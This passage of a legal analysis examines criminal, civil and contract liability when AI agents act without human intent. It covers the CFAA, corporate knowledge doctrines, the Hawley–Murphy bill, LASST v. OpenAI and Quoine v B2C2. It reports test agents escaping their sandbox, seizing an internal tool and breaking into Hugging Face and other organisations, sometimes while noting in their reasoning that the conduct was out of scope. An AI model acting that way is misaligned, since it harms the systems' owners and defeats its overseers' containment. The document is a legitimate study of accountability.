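A user is no easier to convict than an engineer. The restaurant manager in the cheese case wanted salmon and did not know that the agent was opening a stranger's booking. The case of the Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class would be closer under American law. He may have suspected that his agent would have to do something improper and not cared, but that would only make him reckless about the access, and the CFAA requires intent.

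The victim can't easily avoid the problem by suing instead. The CFAA allows civil claims, and Cohen and colleagues think victims could possibly use them to recover damages on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. But the claimant must still prove a violation of the statute, including its mental elements, though to a lower standard than a prosecutor. The statute also expressly bars claims for negligent software design. *LASST v. OpenAI* relies on California's computer crime law, which is worded differently.

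### How a company acquires a guilty mind

Companies can commit crimes in the United States even though they have no minds. Courts attribute an employee's act and state of mind to the company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1909, in a case about a railway that paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers.

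The company's own rules are not necessarily a defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the purchasing agent of a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association promoting the city to convention organisers. His superiors had told him not to make such threats, but the appeals court upheld the company's conviction under competition law.

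If the purchasing agent is software, a court has no employee's intent to attribute to the hotel. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. Johnson quotes him as saying that the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". This seems right as a description of the law, because an employee who hacked Hugging Face to do better on a company test would probably have made OpenAI guilty too, even if OpenAI had forbidden the hacking.

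Prosecutors sometimes add together what several employees knew. The leading case on this "collective knowledge" doctrine is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had failed to file the reports the law required. The judge told the jury that if several employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction.

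Different people at OpenAI saw different warnings between May and July. If their knowledge is combined, OpenAI arguably knew that its agents were getting out of their test environment. But no employee knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the break-in, so even their combined knowledge did not include the access before then. Courts have also been reluctant to combine several people's innocent states of mind into a guilty intent that none of them had.

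### Innocent agents

A person can commit a crime through an innocent person. A thief who tricks a courier into collecting a stranger's parcel, by claiming to own it, has stolen the parcel. Federal law has a similar rule in section 2 of title 18, which punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if they had done it themselves. A user who orders an AI agent to break into a rival's server is therefore guilty, whether or not the agent can have a guilty mind.

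The rule treats the courier's act as the thief's act because the thief has the guilty mind. It requires the person behind the agent to act "willfully", so it does not cover people who intended no crime, such as the engineer who wanted a contained test or the manager who wanted fish.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows that a case about an AI agent can be ordinary when humans know what the agent is doing. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Wargames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, the AI company Perplexity kept accessing Amazon's systems after Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter, and deliberately bypassed Amazon's technical barriers. A federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA, though the appeals court has suspended the resulting injunction while it considers the case.

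Agents can also hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise physical jobs such as taking photographs or attending meetings. If the purchasing agent in the cheese case had paid a courier to collect the wrong pallet, nobody would have committed theft, because the courier would have believed the pallet belonged to the restaurant group and the manager would have known nothing about the collection.

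English law on accessories does not solve this, because an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would make it a crime to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. The safeguards offence is easy to defend because it punishes a deliberate act. Strict criminal liability for hired workers is harsher, since a courier could be convicted for an errand that looked ordinary.

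### Hallevy's three models, and the case against punishing the AI

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out three ways to assign guilt when an AI system commits what would be an offence:

- **Perpetration through another.** The AI is an innocent agent, and the programmer or user who intended the crime is guilty. Hallevy's example is a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night.
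- **Natural and probable consequence.** The programmer or user did not intend this offence, but a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Someone who was merely careless is guilty only if the law has a negligence version of the offence. Someone who was already using the AI for one crime can also be guilty of a further crime it commits along the way.
- **Direct liability.** The AI itself is guilty if it performed the act and met the mental requirement, which Hallevy interprets functionally. Knowledge, for example, means taking in information about the facts and processing it.

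Perpetration through another does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody intended it. Natural and probable consequence fits what happened much better, but in this case it requires an offence of negligent access, which the CFAA does not have. This form of liability would cover a user who sends an agent to steal from one database if the agent also breaks into another.

Direct liability seems less fanciful than it did in 2010, at least on the question of evidence. One of Anthropic's models wrote in its reasoning that its target was real and carried on, which comes close to what Hallevy means by knowledge. It is less clear what a conviction would achieve. Hallevy proposes adapting existing punishments to software, with deletion in place of the death penalty.

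Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch don't think punishing an AI is incoherent (*Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The law already punishes companies, which have no minds, and it has some strict liability offences, which require no proof of a guilty mind. Convicting an AI might also deter the people who would lose a valuable system, and might give victims an official condemnation of what happened to them.

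They nevertheless conclude that it would not be justified, because it could have significant drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law, while modest new offences for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with the problem better. The Hugging Face case supports this view. OpenAI locked away the research model without any court order, so a sentence against the model would have added little and might have drawn attention away from the people who decided to let the test continue.

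### When ignorance becomes recklessness

Each new incident makes it harder for a laboratory to claim ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could make that claim. After several, Kajunju would treat the next one as "at a minimum knowing".

"Knowing" is probably too strong. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person knowingly causes a result if they are practically certain that it will follow. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a negligent person should have been aware of the risk but wasn't. Anthropic's first search found intrusions into three organisations in 141,006 test runs, so nobody starting one more run could be practically certain that it would lead to an intrusion. They could be aware of a risk, so "reckless" is the better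 word.

The purpose of a test partly determines whether its risk is unjustifiable. Above the Law, a legal news site, compares OpenAI's test to a crash test with the brakes removed. It sees no criminal recklessness, because laboratories normally remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, and OpenAI tried to keep the model contained. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, disagrees. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* quotes a letter in which he called both the test and the company's reported failure to act on what it found "reckless".

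The crash-test argument is fairly convincing for the decision to start the test but weak for the decision to continue after staff had traced an alert to the agents, because by then the containment was in doubt. But recklessness depends on what a particular person was aware of. An engineer who had never heard about the agents' earlier escapes was not reckless in restarting the tests, although the company may have been negligent in not telling the engineer about them.

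Timing also matters, because an earlier incident makes a later one reckless only if the people in charge knew about it before they acted. By the September hearing, Hawley could list attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government. But if one group of agents attacks five targets before anybody notices, the laboratory has had only one warning.

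Deliberate ignorance is not a safe defence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court confirmed that a person counts as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid finding out. Under this rule, a laboratory that strongly suspected an intrusion in progress and told its staff not to read the logs could count as knowing about the intrusion, but a laboratory that never thought to check would not.

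Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment and who approved it before turning off any safeguard. This record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness, but it can also prove that the company knew about the risk, so it helps only if the reasons in it are good.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order cannot change the mental states that Congress required in the statute, and its reference to "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" describes a deliberate user. Someone who was only reckless about access would therefore fall outside the CFAA, however strong the evidence, unless Congress amends it.

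### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley chaired the 30 September hearing. *Rogue AI* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026) lists five witnesses, including Ohm and the president of METR. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Hawley put his view in layman's terms as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

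Ohm was more optimistic about civil law than about criminal law. He says in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already hold companies accountable, but that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also suggested giving victims a new right to sue under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. That right would help Hugging Face only if it dropped the requirement of intentional access.

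On 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. As Roll Call describes Hawley's plan, AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives more detailed terms. The bill would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability for two groups:

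- **Operators**, who put an agent to work, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that the agent was capable of it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

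Reports conflict on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote that they planned to. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to announcing legislation. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to start again. Hawley also disagrees with the White House and much of his party on regulating AI.

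The developer rule is much wider than the phrase "reckless design" suggests. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and here it applies to what the agent can do rather than to a particular break-in. A laboratory that tests its models on hacking tasks knows that they can hack, so its liability would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A negligence claim raises a similar question, but under this rule someone could go to prison.

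American law occasionally treats negligence as a crime. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), an appeals court upheld a six-month prison sentence for a railway supervisor in Alaska who had negligently failed to protect an oil pipeline. A backhoe operator on his project accidentally broke the pipeline while the supervisor was at home. Executives have also been prosecuted without having personally done anything wrong. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem.

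Those cases arose in industries with fairly settled norms for covering pipelines and keeping rats out. Norms for containing AI agents are still forming, and a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that a laboratory's safeguards fell short of them. This is a good reason for the bill to specify which safeguards are reasonable, or to leave negligence to the civil courts and reserve prison for recklessness.

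The operator rule has a different problem, which is that a manager who suspected nothing would not be liable under either reported version of it. If Roll Call's description is accurate, a manager who saw the agent hack a booking site last month and let it keep running could be liable for reckless deployment. If the operator must *know* that the agent will cause damage, according to the Taiwanese report, even that manager might escape liability.

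More generally, Bailey told Johnson it was unclear whether amending the CFAA to cover these hacks would help. Hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Congress could partly address this concern by making it an offence to recklessly release any program that breaks into computers by itself, which would cover an escaped worm as well as an escaped AI agent.

As the Taiwanese report describes it, the bill would cover OpenAI's conduct in July if a court found the safeguards unreasonable, and probably also Anthropic's failure to notice that its test machines were online. It would not cover the false murder tip, because filling in a public form is not hacking. A laboratory whose agents escaped despite reasonable safeguards would be neither guilty nor liable, even if it knew that they could hack.

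This is right for a criminal statute but less satisfactory for the victim, and it weakens the White House's argument that liability can replace new regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". The same article reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that if an agent does what would be criminal for a person, it may be that "no one could be liable under current law".

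Weil is right about criminal law. Weil's statement about civil liability is too strong when applied to OpenAI's conduct in July, because Hugging Face has at least an arguable negligence claim, but it fits the case of the careful laboratory well. The Hawley–Murphy bill would leave that laboratory's victims without compensation, which is one reason Weil and Ohm both support some form of strict liability.

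## LASST v. OpenAI and California's bar on blaming the AI

California has its own computer crime law, and its wording fits AI agents somewhat better than the federal statute's. On 29 September 2026, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion broke that law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST also relies on a new California rule that stops defendants from blaming their AI. But the rule does little to help LASST prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is the hardest part of its case.

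### A claimant the agents did not hack

Section 502 of the California Penal Code makes it a crime to access a computer, or cause someone else's access to it, "knowingly and without permission". LASST alleges that OpenAI did this to Hugging Face, used Hugging Face's data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The section also lets a computer's owner sue for damages, including the cost of checking what an intruder altered. Hugging Face could use that right to recover costs that negligence law may treat as purely economic loss, but LASST can't because it doesn't own the computers.

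LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a claimant can sue over a violation of almost any other law, including a criminal one, and has to prove it only to the civil standard. LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees. It isn't seeking damages, which aren't available under the Unfair Competition Law, since private claimants can get only injunctions and the return of money or property.

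Since 2004, private claimants under this law have also had to show that they lost money or property themselves. LASST's claimed loss is that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent at least 200 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court required the work to respond to a threat to the organisation's existing mission and to be separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that LASST diverted nothing, because a group like it routinely briefs people about AI incidents. That reply would probably succeed in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue merely by spending money to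 oppose what the defendant did.

Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that Hugging Face was "the obvious potential plaintiff" but was taking no action, for "structural reasons". One reason may be that Hugging Face does not want to sue a customer that is also one of the largest AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has publicly called the incident serious but the suit "completely without merit".

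### What section 1714.46 removes

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as a bill called AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the cheese case, the restaurant group could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had cancelled the pickup on its own initiative.

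Hardly anyone had tried this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with it and cited only one attempt, Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the defence even without a statute.

The rule may matter most in arguments about causation. A stranger's independent and unforeseeable act can break the causal link between a careless person and the harm. For example, if a driver carelessly blocks a road and a passer-by robs the stranded motorists, the driver probably isn't liable for the robbery. Without the rule, a laboratory might have argued that its AI agent's act broke the link in the same way. Section 1714.46 makes that argument very difficult, because it amounts to claiming that the AI caused the harm on its own.

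An earlier version of the bill might have gone further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes another committee's view that defendants might argue the AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Taken literally, this means the bill would have removed the foreseeability requirement, the main limit on negligence liability. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude evidence about the AI even when it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault.

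The Senate then added a clause protecting that evidence, as the California Assembly's *AB 316* (2025), a summary of the September amendments, records. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which sponsored the bill, told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition. Defendants may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may show that someone else was partly at fault. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the result is roughly this:

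| What OpenAI might argue | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agents did it on their own | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen a break-in of this kind | Allowed |
| Better monitoring would not have prevented it | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Hugging Face's own security was careless | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
| Nobody at OpenAI knew | Not mentioned, but very probably allowed |

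The first two arguments are hard to separate. A lawyer who tells a jury that the agents did something nobody had asked for or expected is making both arguments, and a careful lawyer will stress the second. The bar therefore does not help someone harmed by the agents of a laboratory that took every reasonable precaution. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, accepted that it would not make it easier for claimants to prove their cases, although the group wanted California to adopt a fuller liability regime for AI. The Assembly committee also rejected TechNet's warning that the bill risked imposing strict liability.

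LASST may have trouble using the section because it covers harm "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and LASST lost staff time because it decided to respond. OpenAI could argue that this decision caused LASST's loss, and the section expressly preserves arguments about causation.

### Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly"

An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant proves everything the claim requires. Someone who pleads self-defence, for example, admits the punch but argues that it was justified. "Nobody at OpenAI knew" instead denies that LASST has proved something section 502 requires. The Senate committee stated that claimants must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may present evidence in rebuttal.

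LASST could point out that the protective clause mentions causation, foreseeability and comparative fault but not knowledge. If a court read that omission as barring a defense based on lack of knowledge, a company could be liable for fraud over a false statement made by software even if no one knew it was false. The legislature gave no sign of wanting so large a change.

In California's Penal Code, "knowingly" means knowing the relevant facts, and a person can act knowingly without realising that the act is illegal. It therefore doesn't help OpenAI to show that its engineers thought the tests were lawful. But the law still requires that somebody knew the agents were getting into other people's computers. LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness"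 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST cites METR's investigation, which found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", and an OpenAI blog post in which another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If employees had written those words while doing their jobs, a court could easily find that OpenAI knew. But courts attribute employees' knowledge to a company because employees are people who can know things on its behalf. The Assembly committee justified section 1714.46 by describing AI systems as "tools used by human beings", and on that view an agent has no knowledge to attribute.

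LASST's two positions are not strictly contradictory. Section 1714.46 restricts what a defendant may argue, and a court could enforce it without deciding whether software can know anything. Still, LASST is asking the court to treat the agents as tools when OpenAI wants to blame them and as minds when the claim requires someone to have known. The section does not require a court to treat them as minds.

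The allegation about employees needs less new law but more evidence. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the break-in at Hugging Face until about a week later. But LASST may only have to prove that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were breaking into outside computers, even if nobody knew which company they would enter. Similarly, a person who releases a computer worm, knowing that it will spread to strangers' machines, knowingly causes access to each of them.

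LASST's chronology suggests that staff knew a good deal, but perhaps not that. The agents reached the internet in May through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software tool, and took administrator control of the tool a month later. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline in early July and resumed the tests two days later. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as hundreds of agents "running amok" with OpenAI's knowledge. But Artifactory belonged to OpenAI's own test environment, and getting onto the internet is different from breaking into a stranger's server. These facts are better evidence that staff knew of a *risk*, which points to recklessness. Constantin reports that LASST also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. That attack became public only after July, but LASST's case would be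 much stronger if an employee knew about it before OpenAI restarted the tests.

Wilful blindness is also hard to show. Running the tests without the usual safeguards was a deliberate risk, but it doesn't show that anyone suspected the agents of breaking into outside computers. The restart in July looks worse, but the leaders handling the outage had not heard about the agents' messages, so they could not have deliberately ignored that warning. LASST would need emails or testimony showing that someone suspected intrusions and chose not to look. It might get them through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The public evidence so far supports a finding of negligence much better than a finding of knowledge.

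LASST has a fallback that avoids the problem. A practice can be "unfair" under the Unfair Competition Law without breaking any other law, and LASST argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Under one test, California courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, rather like the Hand formula, and do not require knowledge. But the courts have disagreed for years about which test to apply, and a judge may hesitate to supervise AI research under such a loose standard.

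The word "knowingly" also weakens the remedy. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If OpenAI did not know about the July intrusion, it would have been complying with that order while its agents were inside Hugging Face. LASST also asks for a ban on unlawful or unfair business practices, but courts are wary of injunctions that only tell a defendant to obey the law. An order to keep monitors running, and to stop testing after an escape until staff understand how it happened, would be easier to enforce and more likely to prevent another break-in. Whitmer told Lotz that an injunction should give OpenAI and the wider industry a reason to change how they develop AI, and such an order would do more to achieve that.

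### The state's easier claim

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, and wants it to give up profits from the practices at issue. The state also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. It seeks civil penalties, which private claimants cannot get, and does not have to show that it lost money.

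Bonta's central accusation is that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight" (BBC, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). Knowledge of a danger is much easier to prove than knowledge of a break-in. The purpose of the tests and the use of a sandbox both suggest that OpenAI knew about the danger.

California courts have accepted this kind of knowledge in public nuisance cases. In 2017 an appeals court upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. The court did not require proof that the companies knew which children the paint would poison. OpenAI can answer that the paint companies encouraged the harmful use, whereas it was trying to contain its agents. It can also dispute whether the danger of future hacking interferes with a right shared by the public,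 as a public nuisance must. Its spokesperson objects that the state has singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That objection may help OpenAI show that its conduct was normal for the industry, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to describe the danger as unknown.

Neither the state's case nor LASST's appears to have produced a ruling yet.

### A German ruling and an American regulator's remarks

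In June 2026 a German court also refused to treat an AI's output as someone else's act, in a case about Google's AI summaries of search results. Who counts as the author of a summary matters because German law is lenient towards search engines that merely list other people's pages. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held in 2018 that a search engine need not check those pages in advance and must act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google would find it harder to claim that leniency for sentences its own system wrote.

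But an output can count as a company's own without the company being at fault for it. In 2013 the same Federal Court considered Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" to people searching for a businessman's name. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content, but held that Google would generally be liable only if it failed to act after learning of the violation. Under California's section 1714.46, whose act something was is similarly a separate question from whether anyone was to blame.

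That gap matters less for false summaries than for hacking. Someone harmed by a false statement can often get a German court to stop its publication without proving fault, so deciding that the statement is Google's settles much of the case. Under section 502, even if a court decides that the agents' acts are OpenAI's, LASST must still prove knowledge.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position on 25 September 2026, four days before LASST sued. He spoke against "anthropomorphizing" AI. In a liability dispute, anthropomorphizing makes it easy to talk as though the software caused the harm and no company did.

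Ferguson's remarks are not law and do not bind the courts, the next chairman or the other FTC commissioners, who vote with him on the agency's rules and cases. Bot Mutiny mentions an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and the remarks may indicate how the agency will approach it. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company intended harm, so it could avoid the difficulty LASST faces with "knowingly". Hugging Face could not bring such a case itself, because the federal statute that bans those practices gives private victims no right to sue.

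## Unintended contracts and a deleted database

Contract law depends much less than hacking law on what anybody knew. A company that lets software make deals can owe money under an agreement that none of its staff has read. In the cheese case, for example, the restaurant group may owe the haulier twelve months of business. The dispute is then mostly about when the company can get out of the deal. Contracts also matter when an agent harms the business using it, because the software suppliers' terms usually limit what they will pay.

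### Two programs and a strange price

The leading case on deals between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 was a firm that traded on it through automated software. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's software sold about 309 ether, then worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The price in these 13 trades was around 250 times the market rate. It came about like this:

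1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers.
2. Quoine had been making about 98% of the market-making trades, which keep a supply of offers available to other traders. Without its orders, the list of offers gradually emptied.
3. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining offers that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
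4. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. When it had too few, it used a fallback that B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed earlier, of 10 bitcoin for one ether. That soon became the best offer left.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial, then won again on appeal by four judges to one.

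Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*, meaning a mistake by only one side. A bad bargain is normally binding, but a party can't hold someone to a contract after knowingly taking advantage of their mistake about its terms. Singapore law has two versions of this rule:

- **At common law**, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing.
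- **In equity**, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to prevent injustice, a court can set the contract aside if the other party only *should* have known. But that party must also have behaved unconscionably.

The classic case on what counts as a mistake about terms is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. He had to pay if he was wrong only about the oats' age, even if the farmer had noticed his error, but not if he thought the farmer was *promising* old oats and the farmer knew he thought so.

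The majority in *Quoine* held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The programs had agreed on exactly the price on offer. This holding was probably enough to decide the common law point, but the judges also considered what B2C2 had known.

### Boonen's knowledge and Lord Mance's dissent

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening. If only human knowledge at that moment counted, a firm that traded through software could take advantage of any mistake, however obvious. The majority therefore asked what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its prices followed from his choices.

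The programmer's knowledge mattered from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. So a trader who learns of a rival's error and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent when writing the code. The question was whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and intending to take advantage of the mistake.

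The court found that he had not. He wanted the software to keep running when offers ran out, and to protect B2C2 if an unlikely trade went through. He had also lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. To know about the customers' mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee everything from the forgotten update to the forced purchases.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the common law rule did not fit, but would have used equity to let Quoine cancel the trades. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Boonen himself had seen this, and at 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

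Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and did not think traders had agreed to accept whatever their computers did. He gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, because the same trades could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten a cable. He also did not think his rule would hurt innocent third parties, because a court could refuse to undo a trade if someone else had since bought the bitcoin in good faith.

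The majority objected that this lets traders reconsider a bargain when they had not reserved the right to do so. The traders had chosen to trade without knowing the terms beforehand, and an exchange can always write a rule for cancelling abnormal trades. Quoine had posted such a rule on its website, but had not given users enough notice to make it part of the contract. Mance replied that in most situations where courts grant relief for mistake, the parties could also have written a clause to deal with it.

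Mance seems to have the better argument on these facts. A programmer will hardly ever know that *every* acceptance of a price must be a mistake, so the majority's test will rarely help anyone except the victim of a deliberate trap. But Mance's test is easy to apply only when the error is enormous. If a price were three times the market rate, traders might honestly disagree about whether it resulted from a malfunction or from unusually bad trading conditions.

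### When nobody chose the price

The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs. The law firm Kingsley Napley, commenting on the trial decision, thought the case would have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. The trial judge expected the law to develop once computers could be said to have minds of their own.

Determinism isn't quite the right dividing line, however. The court used the word both for a program that gives the same output every time and for one that cannot develop its own responses. A modern AI model can fit the first description without fitting the second. Engineers can, at least in principle, run a model so that it always answers the same input in the same way, even though nobody chose the answer or could have found it by reading the code. Boonen was connected to the price of 10 bitcoin because he had typed it in, but nobody typed in the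 twelve months of haulage.

It is also unclear who the programmer of such an agent is. The laboratory's engineers know nothing about haulage, the software firm built a general purchasing product, and the manager only wrote an instruction. The judgment also mentions the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", so a court could ask what the deployer knew. A deployer knows enough if it reads in the logs that its agent has learned to find sellers who have misplaced a decimal point, and lets the agent carry on. A deployer that never reads its logs may not know enough, but under Mance's test it can't rely on that ignorance if it suspected something and avoided looking.

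These difficulties are greatest when both sides use software. If a person talks an online shop's agent into selling a car for a dollar, the ordinary rule works well because the buyer knows that the shop did not intend the sale.

### Statutes that make the deal binding

Legislators have mostly settled whether software can make a contract at all. The main statute in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they foresaw software that learns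 from experience and left courts room to treat it as an electronic agent.

UETA gives people more protection from their own mistakes than from their software's. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software can cancel if the software offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This rule would probably have helped the restaurant manager if they had accidentally clicked on a twelve-month contract on a booking site with no confirmation page. It doesn't cover errors by the manager's own agent, which fall under the ordinary law of mistake and raise the same difficulties as in *Quoine*.

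The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one expressly covers non-deterministic systems, and three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 5** prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it.
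- **Article 7** attributes a system's action to whoever the parties have agreed on or, failing that, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this.
- **Article 8** is optional. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

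Article 7 only identifies the person behind the output, and other law determines what that person owes. The guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts, but left that to judges.

Article 8 could release the restaurant group from the haulage deal, depending on what the haulier saw. If the haulier's website accepted an ordinary-looking order automatically, nobody there had reason to suspect anything, and the group must pay. If a salesperson had watched the agent sign up for a year to move one load of salmon, the group would have a good argument for release.

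Its other condition may become harder to meet because, as in negligence, published incidents make strange behaviour by agents easier to expect.

Article 8 might not have settled *Quoine* either. B2C2 could hardly have known about the customers' mistake while nobody was watching, but a reasonable person who saw the trades would have recognised it immediately. The article does not specify whether a court should consider what a party could have known at the time or what a reasonable observer would have recognised when neither side had a human present, so the majority and Mance could both have found support in it.

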